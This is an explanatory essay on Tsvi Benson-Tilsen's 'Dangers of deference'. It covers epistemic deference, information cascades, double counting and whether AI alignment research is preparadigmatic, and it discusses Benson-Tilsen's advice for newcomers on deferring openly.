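# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "Dangers of deference" and independent thinking in AI alignment research

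## What is the post about, and why might a field without a paradigm be a special case?

*Dangers of deference* (2023) is an essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who posts online as TsviBT, about what goes wrong when people adopt other people's views. He wrote it on 2 September 2022 and published it on 8 January 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about advanced AI takes place, and on the EA Forum, the discussion board of the effective altruism movement. It is about 600 words long, and most of it is a list of eleven dangers. The essay doesn't mention AI. Benson-Tilsen made that connection later, in advice to people who want to work on AI alignment, the problem of designing AI systems that do what humans would want.

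Benson-Tilsen has worked on that problem himself. He joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, in June 2017, according to the Foresight Institute's profile of him. MIRI's staff page gives his subject as the foundations of rational agency. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* reports that after seven years he concluded he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he doubts anyone is. On the funding site Manifund, he now describes his work as human intelligence enhancement. This background is relevant to his essay against deference, because someone who thinks that the best people in a field, himself included, have not come near solving its central problem will see little to gain from newcomers copying their conclusions.

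His thesis is that opinions people hold by deferring are "under strong pressure to not function as actual beliefs". People normally use a belief to decide what to do in situations nobody planned for, and they revise it when the evidence changes. Suppose a student thinks a line of research is the most promising one because a senior researcher thinks so. When a surprising experiment comes out, the student cannot tell whether it counts for or against the view without knowing the senior researcher's reasons, and so has to wait to see what the senior researcher makes of it. The opinion may well be true, but the student can't readily revise it or apply it to new situations. The eleven dangers are ways this problem arises in a person or spreads through a group.

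Benson-Tilsen begins by conceding that other people know more than you about many things, and that groups need specialisation and coordination. He also allows for deferring "inquisitively", which means taking someone's opinion as a challenge to try it out and investigate. In the comments, a reader called Sabs compared deference to a forecasting tournament in which everyone copies the player they thought was best at the start, and called it parasitic. Benson-Tilsen disagreed, writing that "One has to defer quite a lot" and that a blunt rule of deferring less is not viable. He wanted a more detailed understanding of which cases do damage. When Sabs answered that the rule would still be good advice for the typical effective altruist, Benson-Tilsen agreed, because effective altruists are especially deferent and might do something sane about it.

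### What deferring means

The essay defines deference only by a few examples: believing what people say, following orders, and adopting their intents or stances. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, had published a fuller account, "Deferring", on the EA Forum in May 2022. He defines deferring as adopting someone else's view on a question over your own, or instead of taking the time to form one.

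Benson-Tilsen separates two motives for deferring. Epistemic deferring is going along with someone because they know better, as when you ask a friend who has been to a town before where to get coffee, and go there. Deferring to authority is going along with someone because the decision is theirs, as when you help a friend cook their dinner and cut the carrots their way, although you think another way is better. This second kind lets people get things done together without first agreeing on everything. The two are easy to confuse at work, where a boss often knows more and also has the right to decide, so an employee can come to believe what the boss meant only as a working assumption. Benson-Tilsen worries mostly about deferring on beliefs.

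Cotton-Barratt argues for epistemic deferring on the grounds that, for most questions, someone else would judge better than you if they had the facts you have. If you want an accurate answer above all and are willing to make the effort to get that person's judgement, you should defer. Often these conditions hold only partly, and then it makes sense to defer partly. For example, someone choosing between two jobs might let their family's opinion settle a close call but ignore it when they have a clear preference.

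Some terms from the same community make partial deferring easier to think about. Suppose a researcher reads the arguments about a safety technique and gives it a 20% chance of working, then moves to 40% after learning that several colleagues she respects put it at 60%. The 20% is her *independent impression*, what she would believe on the arguments alone. The 40% is her *all-things-considered view*, which also gives weight to what others believe. An *inside view* is a view based on a model and arguments that one holds oneself. The EA Forum post *Disagreements about alignment*, for example, comes from someone trying to form "better inside views about AI Safety". (Forecasters use the phrase differently, for intuition about a case as opposed to base rates.) A researcher can have an independent impression and still defer. The trouble Benson-Tilsen describes starts when she has lost track of that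 impression or never formed one.

Philosophers have debated a sharper version of the question, asking what should happen to your own reasons once you know what an expert thinks. Linda Zagzebski holds that the expert's belief should replace them rather than be added to them, a view that Jäger (2022) sets out and criticises in *Epistemic Authority*. The main argument for this view concerns track records. Suppose the expert is right nine times in ten and you are right seven times in ten. According to the argument, if you overrule the expert whenever your own reasons feel strong, you will introduce more errors than you fix, and you will be right nine times in ten only if you follow the expert every time.

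Jäger is not persuaded, because a layperson may have noticed something that the expert never considered. Your own reasons also matter when you and the expert already agree. Let $a$ be the fact that the expert believes $p$, and $r$ a separate reason of your own to believe $p$. As the philosopher Dormandy points out, $P(p \mid a, r) > P(p \mid a)$, so the two together support $p$ better than the expert's word does alone, and discarding $r$ wastes evidence. Another of Jäger's objections is closer to Benson-Tilsen's. A good teacher wants pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong. Pupils who discard that reasoning and adopt the teacher's conclusion never find out, so they may gain a true belief without understanding the subject any better.

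The track-record argument has a more basic requirement, which is that there be a track record to look at.

### Fields without a paradigm

The word "preparadigmatic" comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). On Kuhn's account, researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, meaning a body of theory and method and a set of standards for what counts as a contribution. Most of them spend their careers solving puzzles within it, which Kuhn calls normal science. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools coexist, each with its own foundations. *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?* (2025) quotes Kuhn's description of this period as one of "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution". Kuhn adds that these debates do more to define schools than to produce agreement.

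Cotton-Barratt uses "paradigm" more loosely, to mean a body of knowledge with something like agreed measures of progress. Both a subfield of chemistry and riding a unicycle count. He recommends deferring in the early stages of learning a paradigm, ideally while staying intensely curious about why the teacher might be right. He makes an exception for areas that feel preparadigmatic, such as cause prioritisation, the question of which of the world's problems deserve effort first. There he is "more confused about the correct advice", though he thinks it helps to hear existing ideas.

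He doesn't explain the exception, but the likely reason is that a newcomer to such a field has no agreed measure for judging its experts. Anyone can see who stays on the unicycle. A newcomer who can't judge the chemistry can still tell which chemists are good, because a reaction yields the product or it doesn't, and other chemists can repeat it. But suppose two alignment researchers disagree about whether some training method would keep an AI system honest once it is far more capable than its overseers. They can't yet run the test that would settle it, and they disagree about what counts as evidence in the meantime. The newcomer falls back on seniority, or on how many people already follow each researcher, which is partly a result of earlier deference.

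S.E. Montgomery, a commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay, put rough numbers on a similar idea. Montgomery suggested deferring by default when a field has more than 10,000 experts who are on average at least 95% certain of their claims. When it has 100 experts who are about 60% certain, the advice was to look at the evidence yourself, or at least remember that there is no consensus. Montgomery placed many areas of AI safety near the second description. The figures are only illustrative, and certainty seems the wrong thing to measure, since experts can be very certain and still wrong. Still, Montgomery applied the essay to AI safety within a day of its publication, before its author had done so on that page.

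A preparadigmatic field lacks the easy argument for deferring to others, which is that they have good track records. This doesn't make a newcomer's own judgement any better, because it hasn't been checked either.

Benson-Tilsen made the link to alignment explicit in November 2025, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He calls the piece quickly written and better than nothing. He writes that his only credentials are having tried to solve the hard problem for about a decade and having tried, "with unknown success", to mentor others to do the same. He tells readers that the dangers of deference are "very relevant" to progress on alignment. He also calls the problem "pre-paradigm", meaning that "no one is remotely close to knowing how to go about finding a solution".

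That is a stronger claim than Kuhn's or Cotton-Barratt's, because a field could agree on how to evaluate its work and still have no idea how to reach its goal. A good part of the disagreement about whether alignment is preparadigmatic seems to come from this difference.

### Does alignment still lack a paradigm?

The label is still in use. Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they reason), says in its undated wiki entry *Pre-paradigmatic* that alignment in general is commonly called pre-paradigmatic. But it adds that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems for which agent foundations is trying to find a paradigm.

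Even that much agreement is doubtful across alignment as a whole. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals of alignment: that a system reliably does the task its developers intend, that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, and that it doesn't pursue goals that would set it against human control. These ideals can conflict. Training a model to make up fewer facts helps against misinformation, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object that it makes the model more competent without addressing its goals. One camp can therefore regard another's progress as a setback, which makes the field look a lot like Kuhn's rival schools. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that the goal itself is not well defined, because it presumes a stable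 and identifiable set of human values.

Standards of evidence are in a similar state. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to make a system fail) of its central claim. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 28%, and Navaie coded the papers alone, so the pilot supports little more than the claim that citing such checks is not common. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a study of how language-technology papers specify alignment, reaches a compatible conclusion, that the research "often lacks a shared basis for comparison". Many measures do exist, but few are widely used. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 safety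 benchmarks and puts only seven of them in its "Popular" tier.

Some parts of the field, however, look like normal science. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AI agents work in parallel on one known failure for up to 48 hours. They propose methods, train a model under a fixed budget and post results to a leaderboard, while a separate evaluator keeps the test data out of their reach. Such a contest requires an agreed score. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, thinks safeguards can improve step by step along with the models.

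Lee Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute what they compute, already has a paradigm. In his account, the field inherited nearly all its concepts and methods from computational neuroscience and connectionism, along with their standards for what counts as a contribution. Finding a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network counts for much the same reason as finding a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in a brain. Sharkey is unhappy with this paradigm and thinks the current wave of work within it has entered a crisis. He also grants that whether the field is pre-paradigmatic depends on framing, and that interpretability could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic if viewed as a branch of machine learning. The discussion that followed narrowed to a dispute about terminology. One side wanted a term for areas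 that have no *good* paradigm for the parts that matter, and the other thought "lacks good paradigms" was enough.

Benson-Tilsen argues that the empirical work measures the wrong thing. When a commenter on *Abstract advice* listed recent results, Benson-Tilsen answered that it "barely makes sense" to call such work alignment research, though he thought some of it was good and useful for making the risks visible. He compared the task to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece, and most current work to drawing nicer sketches of the moon by naked eye. If he is right, more leaderboards would not give the field the paradigm it needs.

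Alignment seems to have a paradigm in some areas but not others. Researchers have agreed on scores for particular failures of current models, and Cotton-Barratt's ordinary advice for beginners should apply there. They have no comparable score for whether today's methods will carry over to much more capable systems, which is the question Benson-Tilsen cares about.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, objects instead to what people take the word "preparadigmatic" to imply. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had written that researchers in such a field must spend a lot of effort explaining their own frames and agenda, as a step towards a shared paradigm. Kwa thinks this misreads Kuhn. On his reading, a paradigm wins by solving a few problems that everyone, including rivals, already considers acute, rather than emerging from researchers talking until they settle on an average of their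 frames. He concludes that a researcher should develop an approach far enough to solve something, find out which problems the other schools consider important, and then work on those. He names five people to represent five such schools, including Leike and Nate Soares of MIRI.

This means deferring to others on what to work on while using one's own concepts to work on it. Benson-Tilsen's advice is nearly the opposite, since he tells newcomers to be especially careful about deferring on background questions that influence what they investigate. Kwa's route also requires at least a few problems that all the schools would recognise as important, and there may not be many if Jha and colleagues are right about the competing ideals.

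## How does deferring harm a researcher and a field?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives an example of how deferring can go wrong for a newcomer. Bob wants to get into alignment, so he asks Alice, an expert he trusts, what would be most valuable to work on. She tells him it's probably the robustness of neural networks, meaning how reliably they behave on unusual or hostile inputs.

### Harm to the researcher

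Alice hopefully has a detailed model of how AI could cause a catastrophe and which solutions might prevent it. To answer Bob, she has to compress that model into a word or two, and "robustness" is only the closest match. If Bob starts a robustness project right away, Shah expects him to improve a different kind of robustness from the one Alice meant, which would be useless for alignment. Shah puts Bob's chance of valuable progress at perhaps 1%.

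Now suppose Bob first thinks about how AI risk might actually come down, and concludes that impact regularization (roughly, penalising an AI system for large side effects) matters more. Alice has more experience, so she is more likely to be right about which topic matters more, and if Bob had to bet he should probably bet on her. But he has to choose a project. On the topic he understands, Shah puts his chance of valuable progress at perhaps 50%. If progress on robustness is worth $V_R$ and progress on impact regularization is worth $V_I$, Bob should choose robustness only if

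$$0.01\,V_R > 0.5\,V_I,$$

that is, only if robustness is more than 50 times as valuable. Shah thinks it probably isn't.

The percentages are illustrative, and different ones could change the conclusion. If a few long conversations with Alice raised Bob's chance of success on robustness to 10%, that project would need to be only five times as valuable as the other to match it in expected value. Shah adds that if Alice is around to mentor him, Bob could carry out her research agenda, which would probably have more direct impact than either project. A mentor can supply the missing detail whenever a decision depends on it. The example is therefore a reason not to take an expert's conclusion and work on it alone, but it gives little reason to avoid working on an expert's ideas with the expert's help.

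This loss of detail is the hardest to dispute of the eleven dangers Benson-Tilsen lists, because a conclusion contains less information than the reasoning behind it.

The next two dangers are more speculative. Benson-Tilsen thinks that acting on a borrowed opinion is discouraging, because only part of you can see why the action is good. If Bob's project stalls for three months, his only reason to continue is that Alice recommended it. Benson-Tilsen also thinks that borrowed opinions remove the reason to learn. If Bob will adopt Alice's view whatever he reads, reading won't change what he does, so he will read less. Benson-Tilsen cites no studies for either claim, and plenty of people work happily for years on problems a supervisor chose. The claim about learning has some support from economic theory, discussed below.

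### Copying the wrong thing

Bob at least copied something Alice believes. But people often have to guess an expert's beliefs from her actions, and Benson-Tilsen argues that they guess wrong in a particular direction.

When a commenter asked him to explain this, he replied roughly as follows. Suppose an expert has worked out a belief carefully. When she acts on it, she also relies on many beliefs she has never examined and on habits she formed earlier. Her actions therefore suggest a cruder belief than the one she holds, and her followers adopt the cruder one. When they later run into a contradiction, they avoid rethinking their concepts because that would mean departing from what she seems to believe.

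His example is phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. The phlogiston theory and its rival both predict that a fire in a closed container will go out, so someone who watched a chemist put out a fire with a lid could not tell which theory the chemist held. People could tell the theories apart only after they worked out further implications, and one of them had to become more and more complicated to stay consistent. A follower who copies only what he sees others do never works out those implications.

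People sometimes defer to a belief that nobody holds. Benson-Tilsen describes people who pretend to believe something for the benefit of onlookers, and followers who pick up the pretence. Public relations can cause a related problem if, for example, the head of a research group tells donors that its plan is promising but privately thinks it a long shot. A newcomer who trusts the group may believe what the donors were told and plan her career around it. This would be worse than ordinary deference, because she would be relying on a judgement that nobody in the group had made.

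Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) describes a possible case of a borrowed stance that he met in his work on reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology in human reproduction. People object that it is eugenics, or that it will increase inequality. Even when they accept his answer, they stay uncomfortable and look for another objection. He often gets the impression that they have adopted society's disapproval and are making up reasons for it. But he concedes that he can't tell in any given case, and that someone with a sound intuition they haven't yet put into words would behave the same way. He also thinks that when you haven't thought about a moral question, it is usually right to follow society's judgement.

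This part of the list is conjecture. Benson-Tilsen apologised for not making the explanation clearer or more concrete, and one episode in the history of chemistry can't show how often researchers misread each other. A misreading is also easy to correct when the expert is alive and answers questions.

### Harm to the group

Suppose a researcher has one piece of evidence that favours a claim at odds of 2:1. She tells nine colleagues, and all ten tell you the claim is true. If you started at even odds, you should now be at 2:1, a probability of 67%. If you treat the ten as independent witnesses, you will double-count her evidence by multiplying their odds together, which gives $2^{10} = 1024$ to 1, or 99.9%.

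People make this mistake in experiments. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many subjects failed to correct for overlapping signals. On their scale, 0 means correcting fully and 1 means not correcting at all. The median was 0.68 among 47 people who saw overlapping signals and 0.05 among 47 who saw independent ones. Higher stakes made little difference, with a median of 0.65, but in a simpler version of the task the median fell to 0.00. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that complexity matters most. Correcting for overlap is complex in a research community, because opinions pass through many conversations and listeners seldom know who heard what from whom.

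Benson-Tilsen writes that deferring groups amplify "information cascades" by double counting. This claim combines two mechanisms that can operate separately. The classic model of a cascade is in Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In it, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private signal about whether it is worth adopting, and sees what earlier people chose but not their signals.

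Suppose each signal is right two times in three, so that it is again worth odds of 2:1, and anyone whose evidence is tied follows her own signal. The first two people each follow their own signals. If they make the same choice, the third person knows that two signals favour it, which outweigh her own even if it disagrees, so she makes that choice too. Others can't infer her signal from her choice, so the fourth person and everyone after her are in the same position and choose the same way. If the first two people choose differently, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

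Two signals in a row are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and split with probability 4/9. The group therefore locks into the wrong answer with probability

$$\frac{1/9}{1/9 + 4/9} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

(In the original model, people whose evidence is tied toss a coin, which raises the figure to 2/7.) After ten people have chosen, the chance that the group has locked in is over 98%. If the group took a majority vote of 101 independent signals, it would be wrong only about once in 3,700 times, but nearly all of that information stays private.

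Everyone in this model understands that the people who joined the cascade added no evidence, so confidence stays at 4:1 however long the queue becomes. Wolitzky (2022) makes the same point in *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior*, a lecture for MIT students. Each person who joins is better off, since she is wrong one time in five instead of one time in three. But her joining harms the people who come later, because they never learn what her signal was.

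The two kinds of group respond differently to new evidence. In the cascade model, publicly revealing one contrary signal can be enough to get people to use their own signals again. Double counting makes people surer as the queue grows. A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), describes models in which people who double count can become certain of the wrong answer. Saying whom you are copying would help against double counting, but it would not recover evidence that people never reported.

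Laboratory tests of the cascade model disagree. Anderson and Holt reported in 1997 that their data supported it. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found little sign of the rational updating the model assumes, and the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran an expanded replication with 227 people and found that fewer than 10% could make the deductions involved. If people rely on their own signals more than the model predicts, they will fall into fewer cascades. But participants in these experiments are given their signals, while a researcher may need months of work to get one.

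That cost makes things worse, and models that include it support the claim about learning. Suppose each person must pay a small amount to get a signal. The second person has seen the first one's choice, which is evidence at odds of 2:1. Her own signal could at most produce a tie, so it can't improve on copying, and neither she nor anyone after her will pay for one. The whole group then relies on the first person's signal and is wrong one time in three, no better than someone working alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues report similar results from several more general models, in which even a small cost of investigating stops a group from reliably reaching the truth. These results don't depend on people losing curiosity, only on each person counting the benefit to themselves and ignoring the benefit to others.

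Deferring groups also explore too little, according to Benson-Tilsen, because their members make the same bets. An example in the review shows how this can happen even when everyone sees the result of every attempt. Option A yields 1 or −1, and option B yields 2 or −2. Early evidence favours A, someone tries it, and it yields 1. If B is as likely to succeed as to fail, its expected value is 0, so the next person chooses A, and so does everyone else. In a group of 100 people still to choose, one person who tried B would get 1 less on average than by choosing A, but the other 99 would together gain 49.5 on average from seeing the result. Deference is only part of the problem, since people who had carefully formed their own views would still have a reason to leave B to someone else.

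In these models, a few independent people can help everyone else a lot. If every hundredth person sees only her own signal, and everyone knows this, the rest can eventually learn the truth from what those few do. An expert with strong enough evidence can also overturn a wrong consensus, but Wolitzky adds that others must take her dissent as a sign of expertise rather than error. That condition is hard to meet in a field without a paradigm.

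### Hype, and deference that feeds on itself

Deference could open niches for what Benson-Tilsen calls "non-epistemic processes, such as hype, fraud, and power-grabbing". If ten funders each assume that one of the others has looked closely at a project, a promoter needs to win over only the first, or just appear to have done so. This mechanism is plausible, but his essay gives no example of it. Funders who all did their own checking could be fooled too, though their mistakes would be less likely to coincide.

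The problem gets worse if people choose whom to trust by looking at whom others trust. In the cascade model, if the first person's signal is known to be even slightly better than the rest, the second person defers to her, and so does everyone else. The group then does worse than if her signal had been no better than the others'. Popularity can also depend a good deal on luck. The review cites an experiment with several separate music markets, where people could see which songs earlier participants had downloaded. The popularity rankings in one market correlated very little with those in another. Songs are a matter of taste, though, and researchers have more to go on than download counts.

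The last danger is that all this makes people more deferential in general. Someone who has stopped gathering evidence has less of her own, so deferring looks better to her next time. But when people see only the previous person's choice, and see it imperfectly, errors build up as they copy one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that at some point it becomes worthwhile for someone to gather her own evidence again. Whether deference keeps growing therefore depends on whether people notice how unreliable the copied choices have become.

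### Evidence from the alignment community

Deference can make forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human abilities, known as AI timelines, look more independent than they are. In October 2022, the post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* raised the suspicion that all the community's knowledge of timelines came from "the same (e.g.) ten people", while everyone treated everyone else's views as independent. In the comments, someone recalled that in 2018 over a dozen people had told them AI was about to pass some threshold, because smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter asked a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Counting these as a dozen independent forecasts would have been a bad mistake. But about a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, so the people who copied him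 were right too.

Another commenter pointed out that people can defer without realising it. If someone you admire says AI is a certain number of years away and gives technical reasons, you may think the reasons convinced you when you were trusting the person. You also probably haven't heard the counterarguments.

The post came with a survey that asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) gives the results from the 91 users who answered. The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky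 and Christiano together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments, so these few names overstate the number of independent sources.

The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is out of date, and it was weak evidence even at the time. Respondents were self-selected and weren't asked how much weight they gave each person they named. The line between deferring and having an independent impression was vague. Some people may have named themselves because this community admires having an inside view, and one commenter suggested reading the results as whom people *claim* to defer to. The organiser had expected fewer respondents to report inside views and less variety among the people named. The results fit the worry that a few people had a lot of influence, but they can't show that anyone double counted or that this made the forecasts worse.

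In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen admits that he deferred too. Around 2016, when people asked why he worked on decision theory, he would explain that it could reveal what sorts of agents are possible and so how to set an AI system's values. He now wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew maths. The technical explanation was also true, but anyone who heard only that would have counted him as one more person who had independently concluded that decision theory was the thing to work on.

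Benson-Tilsen thinks the same habit led the whole group to put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory" (convincing everyone not to build AGI). He calls this a correlated failure caused by deference. He thinks Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, was the best strategic thinker on the subject, so in his view people went wrong even though they deferred to the right person. Wei Dai, another longtime contributor to these debates, disputes that Yudkowsky was the right person. Benson-Tilsen also wrote in November 2025 that the consensus on AGI within ten years was somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it seemed, because many people had only taken others' word for it.

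Benson-Tilsen's testimony about his own motives is valuable because few researchers admit to choosing a subject this way. His explanation of the group's choices is less certain. People with mathematical training may have preferred technical work because they were good at it, and people who had thought for themselves about persuading the world to give up AGI may have concluded that it was hopeless. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the early researchers believed before they heard Yudkowsky's views, and apparently nobody recorded that.

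## What does Benson-Tilsen propose instead?

*Dangers of deference* ends with three short recommendations. Benson-Tilsen asks people to keep the dangers in mind when they defer, to keep track of exactly what they are copying, and to give real weight in their decisions to what they can see for themselves. The essay does not recommend that people stop deferring.

For example, suppose a newcomer to a research group expects AGI within five years because she thinks the group's director does. The director may have told her so, in which case she can ask him why. She may have inferred it from the fact that he has stopped saving for retirement, though he could have other reasons for that. Or she may have picked up the group's habit of talking as if time were running out, although nobody has stated a belief. Benson-Tilsen wants her to know which of these happened, because unless the director told her,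 nobody has vouched for the forecast.

Benson-Tilsen describes seeing for yourself in terms of a parliament, in which your own expectations about "facts-on-the-ground" hold a substantial share of the votes. If the newcomer has spent a month on a method her seniors praise, and it failed on every model she tried, that should influence her choice of project even if she can't refute her seniors. She doesn't get a veto, since Benson-Tilsen also tells people not to throw away other people's arguments. He doesn't say how large a share is substantial, and it presumably depends on the question. For example, she has learned a lot in that month about how the method works on today's models, but much less about whether it will matter in ten years.

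The essay also allows for the "inquisitive" deference mentioned earlier, and a commenter suggested a way to practise it. Suppose you give a claim a 10% chance of being true, and a researcher you trust gives it 90%. The commenter's approach would be to stay at 10%, rather than move to 60% because of who she is, and make a note to look into whatever she had looked into, using your own judgement throughout. You would be deferring to her about what is worth investigating, but not about what is true. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this "seems like a better place to defer".

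He also suggested building a separate theory of each person's perspective. You defer to people "about what their theory is, rather than what's true", and the theories can contradict each other. This would help the student described earlier, who couldn't tell whether a surprising experiment counted against his supervisor's view. If he had learned the supervisor's theory as a theory, he could have worked out what it predicts and compared that with a rival theory's predictions. Benson-Tilsen finds this hard himself, because he is reluctant to adopt other people's vocabulary when he can't see that they use it consistently.

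### Deferring openly

Both suggestions take time, and nobody has time to investigate everything. Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) lists ways to reduce the harm of deferring on the questions you won't get to. Most of these involve telling other people what you are doing. He says he only uses the tools "a bit" himself.

You first have to notice that you are deferring. Benson-Tilsen lists some hints, though he says they aren't proof: you associate an idea with a particular person, you can't easily recall the arguments for it or say what would change your mind, or you feel nervous about saying the opposite.

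Suppose a student tells a friend that AI alignment is hard. The friend will probably assume he judged this for himself, and if two of his classmates tell her the same thing, she may count three separate judgements. The student can improve on his statement in several steps.

He can start by admitting that he is deferring to others, and that he thinks alignment is hard but hasn't worked on it. Then he doesn't have to pose as an expert or make up arguments he doesn't rely on. Next he can name his source. If he and his classmates all got the idea from Yudkowsky's essays, the friend will know to count them as one source instead of three. If she knows of a mistake in those essays, she can point it out.

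Then he can separate out his own contribution. In Benson-Tilsen's version of this example, the speaker admits to not having tried alignment, but says that all the experts whose writing about AI makes sense to them call it hard. The speaker's contribution is the judgement about whose writing makes sense. Benson-Tilsen also asks people who update on others' opinions to share the probability they had before updating, which is the independent impression defined earlier.

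The student can also say what would make him stop trusting his source. Benson-Tilsen illustrates this with the question of whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. He couldn't easily follow an argument about the virus's genetics, so if he had a view, it would probably rest on some expert's. But evidence about the expert could still change his mind, such as visible errors, a history of plausible arguments that turned out wrong, or fake credentials.

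Finally, the student can send a challenger to the person he defers to. In some communities, people expect you either to defend a claim in debate or to give it up. Someone who is deferring can't defend the claim well, so he is tempted to pretend that he has worked it out. Benson-Tilsen would let him say that the challenger should debate his source instead, and would hold leaders to the rule more strictly in exchange. After all these steps, the student's claim might become:

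> I think alignment is probably hard, maybe 85%. Most of that comes from Yudkowsky's essays, which make more sense to me than his critics' replies. I also tried to design a safe system, and all three of my designs failed. I'd have said 60% based on that and the arguments alone. If you showed me that he had ignored a serious mistake in his main argument, I'd trust him less, but he's the better person to debate the technical points with.

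The 60% may be the most useful part of this for a group. In the cascade model described earlier, people get stuck because they see others' choices but not the private evidence behind them. If everyone also reported their own evidence, the tenth person would have ten signals to count, including her own. She would be wrong about 14% of the time instead of about 20%, and people further back in the queue would do better still.

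This only works for people who have evidence of their own to report. A student who never tried to design anything could use every tool on the list and still add nothing except his choice of whom to trust. One of Benson-Tilsen's open problems is that it may not be worthwhile for any one person to investigate a question just for themselves, even when the group would benefit a lot if someone did.

Sending challengers to the source also has limits. A well-known researcher can't debate everyone her followers send. The follower also still has to judge whether she has answered her critics, which is hard in a field without agreed standards. Benson-Tilsen himself calls it "fraught" to hold leaders to a stricter rule if they never chose to lead.

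Sometimes people can avoid the difficult question. If the student wants to argue that companies should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, he only needs to claim that nobody has shown alignment to be easy. This is a weaker claim than that alignment is hard, and he may be able to defend it himself.

The other tools are about the deferrer's own attitude. Benson-Tilsen suggests treating the people you defer to as stewards of your judgement. They look after it for now, but you remain responsible for it, keep a record of how they do, and can take it back. He also borrows an idea from Descartes, who lived by a provisional moral code while he doubted everything else. Someone can likewise follow a rule while questioning society's reasons for it. Benson-Tilsen wants people to respect how much work it takes to doubt something important, so that nobody feels ashamed of deferring,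 and he thinks the least respectable thing is to defer while pretending not to.

Admitting to deference could become a substitute for thinking. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that to avoid the correlated failure of the early AI risk community, "We just have to say that we're deferring." Wei Dai objected that people who were going to spend their careers on AI risk could have become experts on the strategic questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that between about 2016 and 2019 he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer and to become experts on key questions, even if it took great effort. He wanted ways to limit the damage from the deference that remained.

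### Stricter advice for alignment researchers

Benson-Tilsen published *Abstract advice* nine days after the tools. It is for people who want to solve what he considers the core problem of alignment, and it leaves much less room for deferring. He tells these readers to assume that they already defer on many important questions. He says this is normal and necessary but will probably prevent them from contributing much, so he advises them to find out where they are deferring and gradually investigate those questions themselves.

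Benson-Tilsen thinks newcomers should still learn from other people. In his view, the field makes little progress partly because few people study the important questions, and partly because others don't build on what those few report. His rule is to study what they have learned but "defer as little as possible". He wants newcomers to be most careful about certain background questions, including what goodness and truth are, and whether concepts ultimately rest on observations or on mathematics. He writes that people often go for years without questioning an assumption about such things, and by then they are stuck in a research life that depends on it.

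This is in tension with his earlier agreement that it is better to defer about what is worth investigating. If newcomers all let the same few people choose their questions, they will explore the same areas even if each reaches an independent answer. The two pieces of advice are compatible if newcomers use a trusted person's tip to decide what to read next week, but not what to assume for the next five years.

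He also warns against questioning assumptions just for show, which he calls the "Outside the Box" Box. The newcomer's question "Alignment to what?" is important, and Benson-Tilsen says it has no known satisfactory answer. But people often ask it because it targets the easiest assumption to challenge, and they use it to avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach them.

The exercise he recommends most strongly is a game called Builder/Breaker. You propose a way to build a safe and useful AGI, look for the fundamental reason it can't work, and then try to build something that survives the objection. He thinks beginners should do this with full proposals, because otherwise they won't learn about what he calls shell games. For example, suppose someone designs an AI system that asks a human overseer before doing anything dangerous. This may look like progress, but the system still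 has to recognise what is dangerous, which is much of the original problem. Someone working only on the asking component can leave that problem to somebody else and never notice that it remains unsolved. Benson-Tilsen suggests breaking five proposals, doing something else for a while, and then breaking one or two new ones of your own and some from the literature. He thinks people should do five or ten times as much of this as they otherwise would.

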